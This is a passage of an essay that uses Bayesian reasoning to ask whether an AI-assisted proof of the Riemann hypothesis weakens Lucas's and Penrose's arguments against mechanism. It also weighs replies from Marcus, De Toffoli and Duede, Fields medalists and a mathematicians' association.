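Suppose an AI system had a 50% chance of playing a major part in a proof this deep if mathematical insight is computable, and a 5% chance if it is not. Its having done so then cuts the odds of the looser claim tenfold. Someone who was 80% confident in that claim goes from odds of 4 to odds of 0.4, or about 29% confidence. Someone who started at 50% ends at about 9%.

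For Lucas's argument the two probabilities are nearly the same, because he accepted that machines could be better than people at nearly all of mathematics. If minds have a special power, mathematicians probably use it on hard problems, so one might still lower the first probability a little, to 0.45. The ratio is then 0.9, and a 20% confidence in his argument falls only to about 18%. For Searle's argument the ratio is 1, since he assumed perfect performance from the start.

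The proof came earlier than nearly everyone expected. Mowshowitz shows that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it in about 2035, and Williams says that Tao had recently speculated about 2050. But an unexpectedly early date does not by itself change the ratio. Even if the chance of success by 2026 was only 0.02 with computable insight and 0.002 without it, the ratio is still 0.1.

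In a fair test, failure must also be able to count in favor of the looser claim. With the first pair of numbers, a failure would have had a probability of 0.95 if insight is not computable and 0.5 if it is, so it would have nearly doubled the odds of that claim. Anyone who would have treated continued failure as support for Penrose should accept the success as evidence against the looser claim.

Applying the tenfold fall again for every theorem in OpenAI's October release would be a mistake, because a second success by the same methods is much less surprising than the first, whichever view is right. The results came from similar systems, trained in similar ways, and some led to others. Alpöge's own timeline, for example, begins with an argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

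Human guidance also matters, because it raises the probability of success if insight is not computable. If Alpöge supplied all the insight and Claude did the labour, the proof is about what a believer in non-computable insight would expect, and the ratio is close to 1. If someone is unsure how to divide the credit and sets the probability of success at 0.25 instead of 0.05, the odds only halve, and 80% confidence that insight is not computable falls to about 67%. Results from a single prompt are therefore useful evidence even when the problems are less famous.

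### Marcus on human guidance

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI, used this point two days after the announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds of people had spent years writing. Fields such as medicine have nothing like Mathlib. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which came from "brute force" and didn't carry over to much else.

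Marcus is right about the guidance, and his point about Mathlib is a good reason not to expect equally fast progress in medicine or law. His comparison with Deep Blue seems weaker, because no search like Deep Blue's could have produced this proof. He also wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said that this figure was a joke and that the written version had about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

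Marcus's claim is still about performance, and an AI system that solved a comparable problem without expert guidance would count against it. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

The same reply is harder for an anti-mechanist to defend. "No computer can do deep mathematics" would become "no computer can do deep mathematics without a mathematician directing it." That is still a claim about performance, though a narrower one, and the Erdős result already counts against it. The same system might be bad at tax returns, but that doesn't help the anti-mechanist, because the claim was about mathematics.

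### De Toffoli and Duede on proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They say that a proof has traditionally contained ideas that people can grasp and pass on, and that anyone able to follow it can check it without having to trust someone else. They think mathematicians should ask again what they want from proofs, now that AI systems produce so many formal ones.

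Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, which he wrote with the help of several AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Anyone who accepted the hypothesis that week was trusting software or the people who had run it.

The requirement is awkward as a definition of proof, though. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and few if any people have understood all of it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's century-old formal definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. He says mathematicians adopted this as the official definition, although they never wrote their papers that way. It would be odd to drop the definition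 just when computers have begun to satisfy it so well.

But De Toffoli was already arguing in 2021 that a mathematical justification has to be something mathematicians can share, so she and Duede did not invent their standard to deny computers the credit. They ask whether a computer's proof gives people understanding, which depends partly on how well the computer explains things. They don't need to claim that the computer itself lacks understanding.

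An AI system can therefore meet their requirement, and in one important case it more or less has. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical zeros of functions related to zeta would have badly disrupted the expected pattern of the primes, and the number theorist Andrew Granville had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks, people working with AI had found much simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford got one by talking with OpenAI's model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called Green's version particularly elegant. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got a version down to three pages.

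Human experts also unpacked the proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). So the claim that AI proofs give people no understanding is too broad. It fairly described the full Riemann proof in November, but it may not for long. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the full proof's ideas for themselves.

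### The Fields medalists on the goal of mathematics

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

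The medalists' claim is about what mathematics is for, not about what computers can do or whether they can understand. The medalists had accepted that computers could perform this way before the most famous example arrived, so they cannot have changed their standard in response to it. They could be right even if mechanism is true, just as a person might enjoy climbing a mountain and gain nothing from being told that a drone has reached the top.

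The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes dependence on AI companies, went further in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It objected that nobody could take responsibility for the proof or claim to understand it, and that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty" that it was correct. The first objection raises a serious concern about accountability, but it has no bearing on what computers can do. The second looks weaker after all the checks on the proof. Mathematicians can't be fully certain of one another's proofs either, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem showed when its error went unnoticed for eleven years.

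### When a change of claim matters

So none of these critics has made the switch Turing complained about in 1950, from denying that a machine can do something to denying that it understands what it does. But their replies make that switch easy for others. Someone who used to say that no computer could prove the Riemann hypothesis can now say that Claude proved it without understanding it.

A system that finds mathematical proofs might still lack whatever mathematicians have. Searle would have said the same, and his argument never depended on computers failing. But this is a new position for people who first argued that computers couldn't match human performance, and they need new reasons for it. They can no longer rely on the fact that mathematicians have insights, because the question is now whether a system could find the same proofs without whatever mathematicians have.

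The change would especially weaken Penrose's case for new physics, which depends on the claim that mathematicians can do things no computer can. If a computer without consciousness could get all the results mathematicians get, known physics might be enough to explain everything they write and say. Consciousness would still need an explanation, but mathematics would no longer give any reason to think that explanation is non-computable.
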